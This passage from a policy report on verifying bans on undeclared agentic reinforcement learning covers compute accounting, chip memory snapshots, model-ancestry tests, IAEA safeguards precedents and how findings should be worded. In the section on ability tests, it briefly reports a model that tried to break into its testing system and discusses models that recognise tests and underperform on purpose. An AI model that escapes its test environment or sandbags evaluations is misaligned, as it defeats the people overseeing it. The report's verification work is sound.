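Daily accounts would expose the ten-hour run even if they were fairly inaccurate, because it would take up 42% of the day's capacity. They would do little to expose the year-long run. If an agreement limited how much undeclared computing any group of chips could do, the limit would have to take the bottom row into account.

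One unexplained memory snapshot is direct evidence, so the inspector doesn't have to find a small difference between two very large totals. About 2,100 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a million-hour run, whether it lasts six weeks or a year. For runs of this size, snapshots are therefore more promising than energy totals, provided the chips' logging software is secure and no chips are exempt. If 5% of the fleet were exempt, the inspector would again have 43.8 million hours to explain by other means.

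## Examining a model whose history is in doubt

A memory snapshot, a whistleblower or a test of another company's service may lead an inspector to a model that no transcript explains. If the inspector obtains this model, X, they must examine X itself to find out whether it descends from the certified weights W, whether anyone trained it with reinforcement learning, and how well it can act on its own.

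### Whether the model descends from W

Ancestry is the easiest of these to establish. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose order makes no difference to the output. The order is an accident of the random starting weights, and further training normally leaves it alone. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test whether two models share an origin. A program pairs each unit in X with the most similar unit in W. If X descends from W, the first unit should match the first, the second should match the second, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the matches should come in random order. The program measures the agreement with a rank correlation:

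r = 1 − 6 · Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer, and π(i) is the position in W of the unit that matches unit i in X. The correlation r is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. With five units, a random order would match perfectly once in 120 tries. Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units in a layer, so a high correlation there is practically never a coincidence. The program converts r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close between unrelated models.

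Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. These included pairs with a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its parent's original training. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. The outputs of Code Llama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two unrelated models did.

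The inspector controls the false-alarm rate. An inspector who acts only on p-values below one in a million should wrongly accuse about one unrelated model in a million. This guarantee depends on assumptions about W's training, not X's, so the inspector doesn't have to trust whoever supplied X.

Someone can defeat the basic test by rearranging X's file in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version that still works after this rearrangement. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a test that does. It still detected a related model after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on parts of a model, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably used to build a smaller model. An inspector might therefore be able to match a fragment from a chip's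 memory with W.

The test can't distinguish a parent model from a sibling. If W and X both come from the same published model, they will match even if neither developer saw the other's weights. A model distilled from W counts as unrelated if its training started from its own random initialization.

If the inspector can query X but not open its file, W's training data can help, because a model's memory of its training texts fades in the way Choi and colleagues measured. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability the suspect model assigns to a sample of W's training texts, then check whether texts used later in W's training get higher probabilities. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

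The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero and could easily be chance, but with a million texts it is ten standard errors from zero. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had made three of those six much worse at predicting ordinary text.

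The same test exposed a probable error in a published training record. One of the Pythia models was documented as having trained on data with the duplicates removed, but the test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that it had trained on the version with duplicates.

An inspector needs the order of W's training data to run this test, and that order is in W's transcript. The inspector can't tell from the transcript that somebody trained a copy, but can use it to help identify the copy once it is found. But descent from W isn't a violation in itself, because the agreement permits many kinds of further training.

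### What reinforcement learning does to the weights

Once the inspector knows X's parent, a program can subtract the parent's weights from X's and examine the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for published models and found that reinforcement learning had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful measure on newer models and found 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. A threshold of 25% unchanged weights would have sorted all of these models correctly.

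It would still be a poor test, because much of the pattern comes from rounding. Developers usually run models in a 16-bit number format, which rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 0.0004. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003, less than a hundredth of that. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which these changes add up, but many never become large enough to alter the 16-bit weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same after each step, even though the computed update was nonzero for nearly all of them.

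The pattern therefore depends on settings that the developer chooses. *The Path Not Taken* reports that the pattern largely disappeared with a higher learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates not much higher than usual made training unstable, which limits how far a developer could raise the rate. But they also cite a finding that training entirely in a 32-bit format removes the pattern.

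A worse problem for an inspector is that the pattern doesn't follow the line between reinforcement learning and supervised training. All but one of these figures come from Mukherjee and colleagues:

| Training | Loss | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewards | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on filtered answers like its own | Supervised | 91.2% |
| The same model, with repeated rounds of answering and filtering | Supervised | 69.4% |
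| Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary examples | Supervised | 6.8% |
| Small Qwen model on R1's outputs (*The Path Not Taken*) | Supervised | 2.8% |
| Zephyr-7B on unfamiliar pairs of better and worse answers | Preference | 7.7% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how closely the training texts resemble what the model would have written anyway. A test for this trace would be useful under an agreement that also banned training a model on its own successful attempts, because that leaves much the same trace as reinforcement learning. But the test would also flag a developer who had trained a model on its own harmless summaries, and it would miss distillation entirely.

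Supervised training can also hide the trace of reinforcement learning. One model in *The Path Not Taken* went through a supervised stage that left 0.6% of its weights unchanged, then a reinforcement learning stage that left 69.5% unchanged. An inspector with only the original and final models would see that nearly every weight had changed.

The direction of the weight changes isn't a dependable sign either. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports that, in experiments with one starting model and one subject, reinforcement learning on fresh attempts moved the weights almost at right angles to supervised training. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement learning runs were also almost at right angles to each other. In a space with billions of dimensions, most unrelated changes are nearly at right angles, so there may be no common direction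 for the inspector to look for.

The inspector could test X for training on particular tasks rather than study its weights. The usual methods detect texts to which the model assigns unexpectedly high probabilities. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers and doesn't directly teach it to reproduce given texts, so these methods have less to detect, as *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) proposes examining the model's answers instead, because a model's reasoning becomes less varied on questions it has practised.

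Tests at realistic scale have been discouraging. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put a model with 7 billion weights through supervised training on 2.15 million examples, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts. They tested 12 methods for distinguishing items the model had trained on from similar items held back. On average, the best method ranked a training item above a held-back one 52.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the model after reinforcement learning, no method did better than 57.1% on any of the four kinds of task.

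### Marks planted in advance

An auditor can get a clearer signal by planting something for the model to learn. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, designed their test for a company that promises not to use customers' documents in reinforcement learning. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives good ratings to answers that respond to it in an odd style, such as with a particular series of emojis. If the company trains on the documents and ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to use that style when it sees the marker. The auditor measures

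s = E[ log p(style | document with marker) − log p(style | same document without it) ]

Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models for each of two sets of documents, and half of the models were trained in breach of the promise. With the false-alarm rate held to 10%, the test detected 67% of the violations on one set and 60% on the other. These figures are very uncertain, and the interval for the first is 33% to 77%. The average effect was also small, making the odd style only about 8% more likely.

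Most of the companies the test flags could be innocent, even though it catches 67% of those that break the promise. If 5% of companies broke it, the test would correctly flag 3.35% of all companies and wrongly flag 9.5%, so only about a quarter of the flagged companies would have broken the promise.

The planted examples also have to make up about 1% of the training data, and the signal disappears below 0.1%. For a run with 144,000 examples, 1% is 1,440. The auditor has to plant these canaries before training starts, so nobody can add them to X after finding it.

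The method would need considerable changes to work for a tool-only agreement. It detects whether reinforcement learning used certain documents, and even the honest companies in the experiment used reinforcement learning. A developer secretly training an agent would also choose its own tasks, and a program would probably score the attempts, so the inspector would have no ratings to give. Canaries are more promising where a developer learns from its users after release.

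### What a test of ability can show

An inspector can also give X long tasks, such as repairing a large program or researching a question over several hours, and see how often it succeeds without help. A high score is a good reason to ask for X's training history, but it doesn't show how X was trained. *ASTRA* (2026) reports that supervised training and reinforcement learning both improved a model's multi-step tool use, although reinforcement learning improved it more. Distillation can have a similar effect. *SIA* (2026) describes gains on three tasks, including legal questions and GPU programming, that came from better scaffolding, with the model's weights unchanged.

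Running W and X in the same scaffold rules out that last explanation. Suppose W completes 20 of 100 tasks and X completes 60. If the ancestry test has also shown that X descends from W, somebody has almost certainly trained X to do this kind of work, but the inspector still wouldn't know how.

The score can also be too high because the model cheated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, once gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. AISI reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. An inspector looking for autonomous agents might learn more from that behaviour than from the score.

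Low scores are harder to interpret. The inspector may have used a poor scaffold, allowed too little time or supplied the wrong tools. The model may also have recognised the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, so an inspector can't assume that X did its best. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

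A model that recognises a test may not deliberately fail it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's earlier work, says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer who wanted X to look harmless would have a motive to prompt it to underperform.

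All of these examinations are therefore better at finding evidence of undeclared training than at ruling it out. If X matches W's hidden units and far outperforms W, the developer would need to explain both findings. But if X shows no match, no trace and a low score, it could still be a distilled agent that detected the test and underperformed. None of the results apply to a model the inspector never received.

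### Regulating ability instead of training method

Training methods are hard to identify from a finished model, so an agreement could instead restrict what models can do, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. A capable agent is dangerous whether it learned from rewards or from another agent's transcripts, and a ban on reinforcement learning would cover only the first case. With a limit on ability, inspectors would also not have to settle whether imitating filtered attempts counts as reinforcement learning. They could test a model even without any record of its training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides might eventually run such tests without revealing the model's secrets.

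But showing that a model is within a limit on ability relies on low scores, the least dependable result in this section. A model's ability also changes with its scaffold, so one that passes in January could exceed the limit in June without further training. And a model can be tested only once it exists, when somebody may already have copied it, whereas a ban on a training method applies from the first forbidden step.

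Bengio and colleagues object to reinforcement learning partly because it can give a system goals its developers didn't intend. Two models with the same score on a test of ability could have different goals, and the test wouldn't show it. Baker and colleagues note that governments may want to know a model's training history for related reasons, such as to learn whether somebody deliberately removed its safeguards.

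Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would avoid some of these problems. The agreement could require a complete transcript for any model that scores above a set level on autonomous tasks, and treat the lack of one as a violation. If X scored above that level, the inspector wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used reinforcement learning. The rule would be hard on developers of older models, because many of those models have no such records. It also wouldn't catch a model that concealed its ability or one that inspectors didn't know about.

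## Combining the evidence and wording a finding

By this point an inspector may hold a verified transcript, a sample of re-run answers, a year of memory snapshots and perhaps a model that looks suspicious. Somebody has to turn this evidence into a written finding that governments can rely on. Nuclear inspectors have the most experience of writing such findings, and in 1991 they learned that an accurate finding can leave out a great deal.

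### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

Plant operators keep accounts of their declared uranium and plutonium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count, weigh and sample the material to check those accounts. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it between visits. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1999), this system relied on the tacit assumption that each state had declared everything. Routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared facilities, so inspectors had little chance of noticing a separate programme that used no declared material.

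Soon after the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had such a programme. It had been secretly enriching uranium for weapons and working on prototypes of them. The safeguards on its declared material had worked, but that was no evidence about the rest, just as an accurate transcript for W is no evidence about the weekend copy. The inspectors had powers that the UN Security Council imposed after Iraq's defeat. A former inspector calls these "dream conditions for verification" in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

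The IAEA needed measures that states would accept in peacetime. Its board affirmed in 1992 that a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material a state should have declared, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples outside declared locations. They then check whether the state's account fits everything else they know about the state.

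Inspectors made the same kind of comparison in two other cases in the 1990s, with different results. North Korea's declaration didn't match the inspectors' own findings about its plutonium, and other information pointed to two undeclared waste stores. North Korea refused access to them, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons before it joined the system, so inspectors had to reconstruct the history of its weapons program. South Africa gave them access to its old operating records and disused facilities, and in 1995 the IAEA concluded that its declaration was complete.

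### What the IAEA is willing to sign

The IAEA publishes a conclusion about each state every year, and the wording depends on what its inspectors were allowed to see. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the strongest, known as the broader conclusion, is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, an Additional Protocol, a finished evaluation, and no indication of diversion or undeclared activity. If the state has no protocol, or the search for undeclared activity is unfinished, the inspectors can write only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

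The IAEA reports that, of the 137 states with both instruments in 2024, it reached the broader conclusion for 75 and the weaker one for 61. It drew no conclusion for 15 states that still had an outdated protocol for countries with little nuclear material.

An AI inspector would need the same freedom the IAEA has to write "no conclusion", which is not an accusation, and should give the reason. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA again could not reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine in 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared material. The inspectors had found nothing to suggest cheating. The IAEA also drew no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, but in that case the EU blames Iran's persistent lack of cooperation.

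### What carries over to AI

The IAEA's way of grading its conclusions carries over well to training inspections. The agency says it has enough information and access to give credible assurance about undeclared activities only in states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. Similarly, an inspector with access only to training transcripts should never make a finding about all of a model's training, however good the transcripts are.

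The accounting carries over less well. Taking a kilogram of plutonium from a store leaves the store a kilogram short, but when somebody copied W on 5 March, the original file stayed in place with the same hash. Accelerator-hours are scarce, like plutonium, so compute accounting can support claim B where an inventory of weights can't. But an inspector can't return a year later and measure the hours again. This also limits the South African precedent. Company B might open all its old files on the second stage of the customer-service model's training, but inspectors would have no leftover material to measure to check whether the files were complete.

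Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how small a loss they have to detect and how soon, because a bomb needs a certain quantity of material and converting that material takes time. Published reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, start at 28 GPU-hours, and a trained model works as soon as the run ends. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that detecting a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the result provides information but no warning. Monthly inspections could catch a six-week run before it finished, but a ten-hour run would be over long before the next inspection.

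In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that activities inside a state are civilian. Arms-control verification lets states check each other's compliance with an agreement, using methods that range from very intrusive inspections, as under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to entirely remote monitoring, as for the nuclear test ban. A tool-only agreement between rival powers would combine the two, because states would be checking each other but much of the evidence would be inside private companies doing mostly legal work.

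### Adding up the evidence

To see how much each check contributes, start with a 10% chance that the developer carried out an undeclared run this year. If a check finds nothing, the chance becomes

P(run | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance before the check, d is the probability that the check detects a run, and f is the probability of a false alarm when there was no run.

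For the transcript of W, d and f are equal. An honest transcript might fail 1% of the time because of a technical fault, but that rate is the same whether or not somebody trained a copy. The terms (1 − d) and (1 − f) therefore cancel, and the chance stays at 10%.

Now suppose compute accounting catches a hidden run 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If 100 of 1,000 developers in the same position carried out a hidden run, accounting catches 80 of them. The other 20 get a clean result, along with the 900 honest developers, so the chance that a developer with a clean result is hiding a run is 20/920, or about 2.2%.

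A second check that also catches 80% of cheats would reduce the 20 to 4, and the chance to 4/904, or 0.4%. These figures hold only if cheats that escape accounting are no more likely than other cheats to escape the second check, and they may well be more likely. For example, if both checks cover only listed sites, a cheat at an unlisted site escapes both.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 cheats used unlisted sites. To catch 80 in total, each check must find 80 of the 90 at listed sites, so each misses one cheat in nine there. Together they miss about one of the 90, plus all 10 at unlisted sites. The table shows what two clean results are worth as this blind spot grows:

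| Cheats at unlisted sites, out of 100 | Cheats that each check misses | Cheats that both miss | Chance of a hidden run after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 20 | 11 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.2% |

In the last row the second check is worthless, though its detection rate is the same as in the first.

A weak check with a different blind spot can therefore help more than another strong one. In the middle row, a third check of listed sites with the same 80% detection rate would lower the chance only from 1.2% to 1.1%. A whistleblower programme that caught half of all cheats, wherever they worked, would lower it to 0.6%.

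Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification, some in the chips, some in separate monitoring devices and some relying on people. The chip and device layers all fail to cover chips that verifiers do not know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, leaves unknown data centres out of scope, though it calls them a very important problem and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.

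False alarms do little to weaken a clean result, but they can greatly weaken an accusation. If accounting also raised an alarm for 5% of the 900 honest developers, it would flag 45 of them along with the 80 cheats, so more than a third of the flagged developers would be innocent. An alarm should therefore lead first to closer inspection, as the discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium did.

These figures also cover only one year. If there were a 10% chance of a run each year and the check still caught 80% of runs, then after ten years without a detection there would be about a 20% chance that at least one run had gone unnoticed. A developer who trained a new secret agent every year would have a 99% chance of being caught within three years. The check therefore works well against a continuing programme, but one missed run may be enough, since the developer can keep the weights indefinitely.

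### Findings a verifier may sign

A finding should claim no more than its evidence supports. The table runs from the narrowest claim to the strongest one that an inspector could reasonably make about a group of known sites:

| Finding | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| These steps reproduce these weights, within tolerance δ. | Re-runs of randomly chosen segments, or cryptographic proofs |
| The developer took these steps, starting from an agreed seed. | The above, plus commitments dated before and during training and an unbroken chain of hashes back to the seed |
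| These steps included no agentic reinforcement learning. | The above, plus a reading of the data, losses and rewards and a history for every dataset |
| These weights produced at least 99% of this service's logged answers in March. | A complete log, committed before the inspector drew a random sample, and re-runs or attestation for the sampled answers |
| The inspector found no unexplained work above this size at the listed sites in this period. | A checked list of chips, with memory snapshots or compute accounts precise enough for that size |
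| No indication of undeclared agentic reinforcement learning at listed sites in this period. | The finding on unexplained work, a reading of every declared run's transcript and an explanation for every anomaly |

A verifier can sign the finding about deployed answers without evidence about other sites or runs. The last finding doesn't follow from the findings about W. An inspector could sign it even if the developer had lost part of W's transcript, as long as all of the chips' work in that period was explained.

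Even the last finding is weaker than the IAEA's broader conclusion, which covers a whole state. The inspector could drop the words "at listed sites" only after searching for hidden data centres, using chip sales, electricity records, whistleblowers and intelligence, with the right to visit any suspicious building. Without that search, the finding doesn't establish claim B, because it leaves out any run on unlisted chips.

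"No indication" also needs a number beside it, because an inspector who never left the office could truthfully report no indication of anything. One unexplained snapshot can refute the statement that no forbidden run took place, but no quantity of clean snapshots can prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the challenges of verification, although it considers AI verification potentially workable. The way to deal with the asymmetry is to state what the search would probably have found:

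> From 1 January to 31 December, the verifier inspected 2,100 randomly chosen chips at the listed sites and traced every memory snapshot to a declared run. The verifier also read the transcripts of all declared runs. The verifier found no indication of undeclared agentic reinforcement learning at these sites. If a run of one million accelerator-hours had taken place there, the inspections would have had a 90% chance of detecting it, assuming that the chips' logging software was secure. The chance of detecting a smaller run would have been lower, and this finding does not cover other sites.

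A minister who initially saw a 10% chance of a run that size at those sites could use the 90% figure to lower that estimate to about 1%. The minister could not do this with the words "no indication" alone.

### Rules that ask for less

Negotiators could choose a rule that needs fewer of these findings. The wordings below and the figure of 10^23 operations are only illustrations. The weekend run would exceed that figure at realistic speeds.

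| Treaty wording | What the inspector has to establish | Status of the weekend run |
|---|---|---|
| No party shall permit agentic reinforcement learning. | Nobody did any within the agreement's scope | Forbidden |
| Developers shall declare every training run above 10^23 operations before it begins. | Nobody began a large run without declaring it | Legal if declared |
| No developer shall spend more than 10^23 operations on post-training a model. | No model exceeded the limit | Forbidden, but a run one-tenth the size would be legal |
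| No developer shall offer a model to the public without a certificate for its training. | Every public service uses a certified model | Legal as long as the copy stays private |

Daley uses a rule like the second as a test case for an agreement between the United States and China, meant to give each side warning of what the other was doing. Under this rule, inspectors would not have to decide whether a run counted as agentic, because any large undeclared run would be a violation. They would still need complete compute accounts, and they would have to add up the pieces of any run a developer had split.

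A duty to declare also gives developers less reason to hide, since those who declare honestly give up some secrecy but keep the model. If this lowered the initial chance of a hidden run from 10% to 3%, a clean result from the same 80% check would leave a 0.6% chance. However, a developer could declare an autonomous agent and then train it. AMC Insights (2026) supports starting with rules of this kind. Its arms control review finds that oversight often, though not always, increases with risk, and that reporting duties and agreed triggers would be more feasible for frontier AI than deep access to systems and training data.

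A cap on post-training is closer to a ban on agents. Such a cap fits the approach of Scher and colleagues, whose treaty draft would restrict the scale of training while preserving access to current, safe applications. The inspector would count operations and could ignore most of the argument about whether imitating successful attempts is reinforcement learning. But the cap has to cover rollout generation, since a cap on gradient steps alone would miss most of the computation.

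The treaty would also have to define where pre-training ends, or a developer could move reinforcement learning earlier and call it something else. Because a cap treats all post-training alike, a large programme of safety training might exceed it, while the distilled programming agent in *SERA* would be far below it.

Certifying only deployed models would be the easiest rule to introduce, because it requires no accounts of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues give a similar example, in which developers may deploy powerful models widely only after an evaluation of the risks to international security. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong also notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Such proof would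 suit this rule, which concerns what a known service did. The rule would protect the public from an uncertified agent but would let a developer's own staff use one.

Certification would do little for a government worried mainly about secret research agents, though it might be all a consumer protection agency needs. Of the three, declaration looks like the most useful first step towards a tool-only agreement, because it requires the chip lists and compute accounts that a ban would also need.

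### How much doubt is acceptable

All these rules leave some chance of an undetected violation, and governments would have to decide how much they can accept. Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. If they had recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 3% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. Real inspectors would have chosen more cleverly, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would tolerate, not the results of a calculation like this. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground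 tests.

Technical evidence narrows that judgement but doesn't settle it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives the example of muffling a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which is a real technique. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of hiding a test made the treaty worthless. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what would happen to a country caught doing it. Opponents of a tool-only agreement could argue similarly from the fact that 114 chips supply a million accelerator-hours in a year.

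Daley thinks better monitoring may not end the dispute and could make it worse. Chip records that reveal a hidden run may also reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, how reliable its machines are and how fast a country could expand its computing. A government that fears this will restrict access, which gives the other side more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can verify what inspectors collect, keep and disclose, but admits that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

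Panda and McKeon also see politics as the main obstacle. They argue that domestic and international politics did more than technical limits to prevent strong nuclear inspections. In their view, uncertainty about an adversary encourages governments to plan for the worst case, and good verification helps them avoid this. They also note that governments find worst cases harder to dismiss the more dangerous a technology is, and in AI one common fear is that an adversary will cross a key threshold first. Daley concedes that if a temporary lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to accept monitoring. A 2% chance of a secret run matters much more if the run would give one country a lasting advantage than if it would produce a slightly better programming assistant.

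Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about what technical work can do. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November with American, Chinese and European contributors, they consider how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked through oversight, proofs or the computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and would have to be acceptable to both sides, and they want the two countries to develop them in a way that both can trust. Daley also supports joint testing, but points out that the scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which is too slow for AI.

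The disagreement is partly about what to demand. Daley writes, "We will not prove the negative," and would settle for detecting serious cheating early enough to respond. That standard seems right for a claim as broad as B. Turning a goal into a checkable claim helps the inspector only if the claim is narrower than B, with named sites, a minimum run size and a fixed period.

Even then, two governments could read the same finding differently. After a clean result from the 80% check, a government that had put the chance of a hidden run at 1% would lower it to 0.2%. A government that had started at 50% would still be at 17%, and might reasonably refuse to rely on the agreement. Negotiators can't write a shared level of suspicion into a treaty, but they can agree on the number of inspections. For a million-hour run at the listed sites, and an initial chance of 10%, the options would be:

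| Chip inspections per year | Chance of detecting the run | Chance of a hidden run after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 68% | 3.4% |
| 2,100 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 4,200 | 99% | 0.1% |
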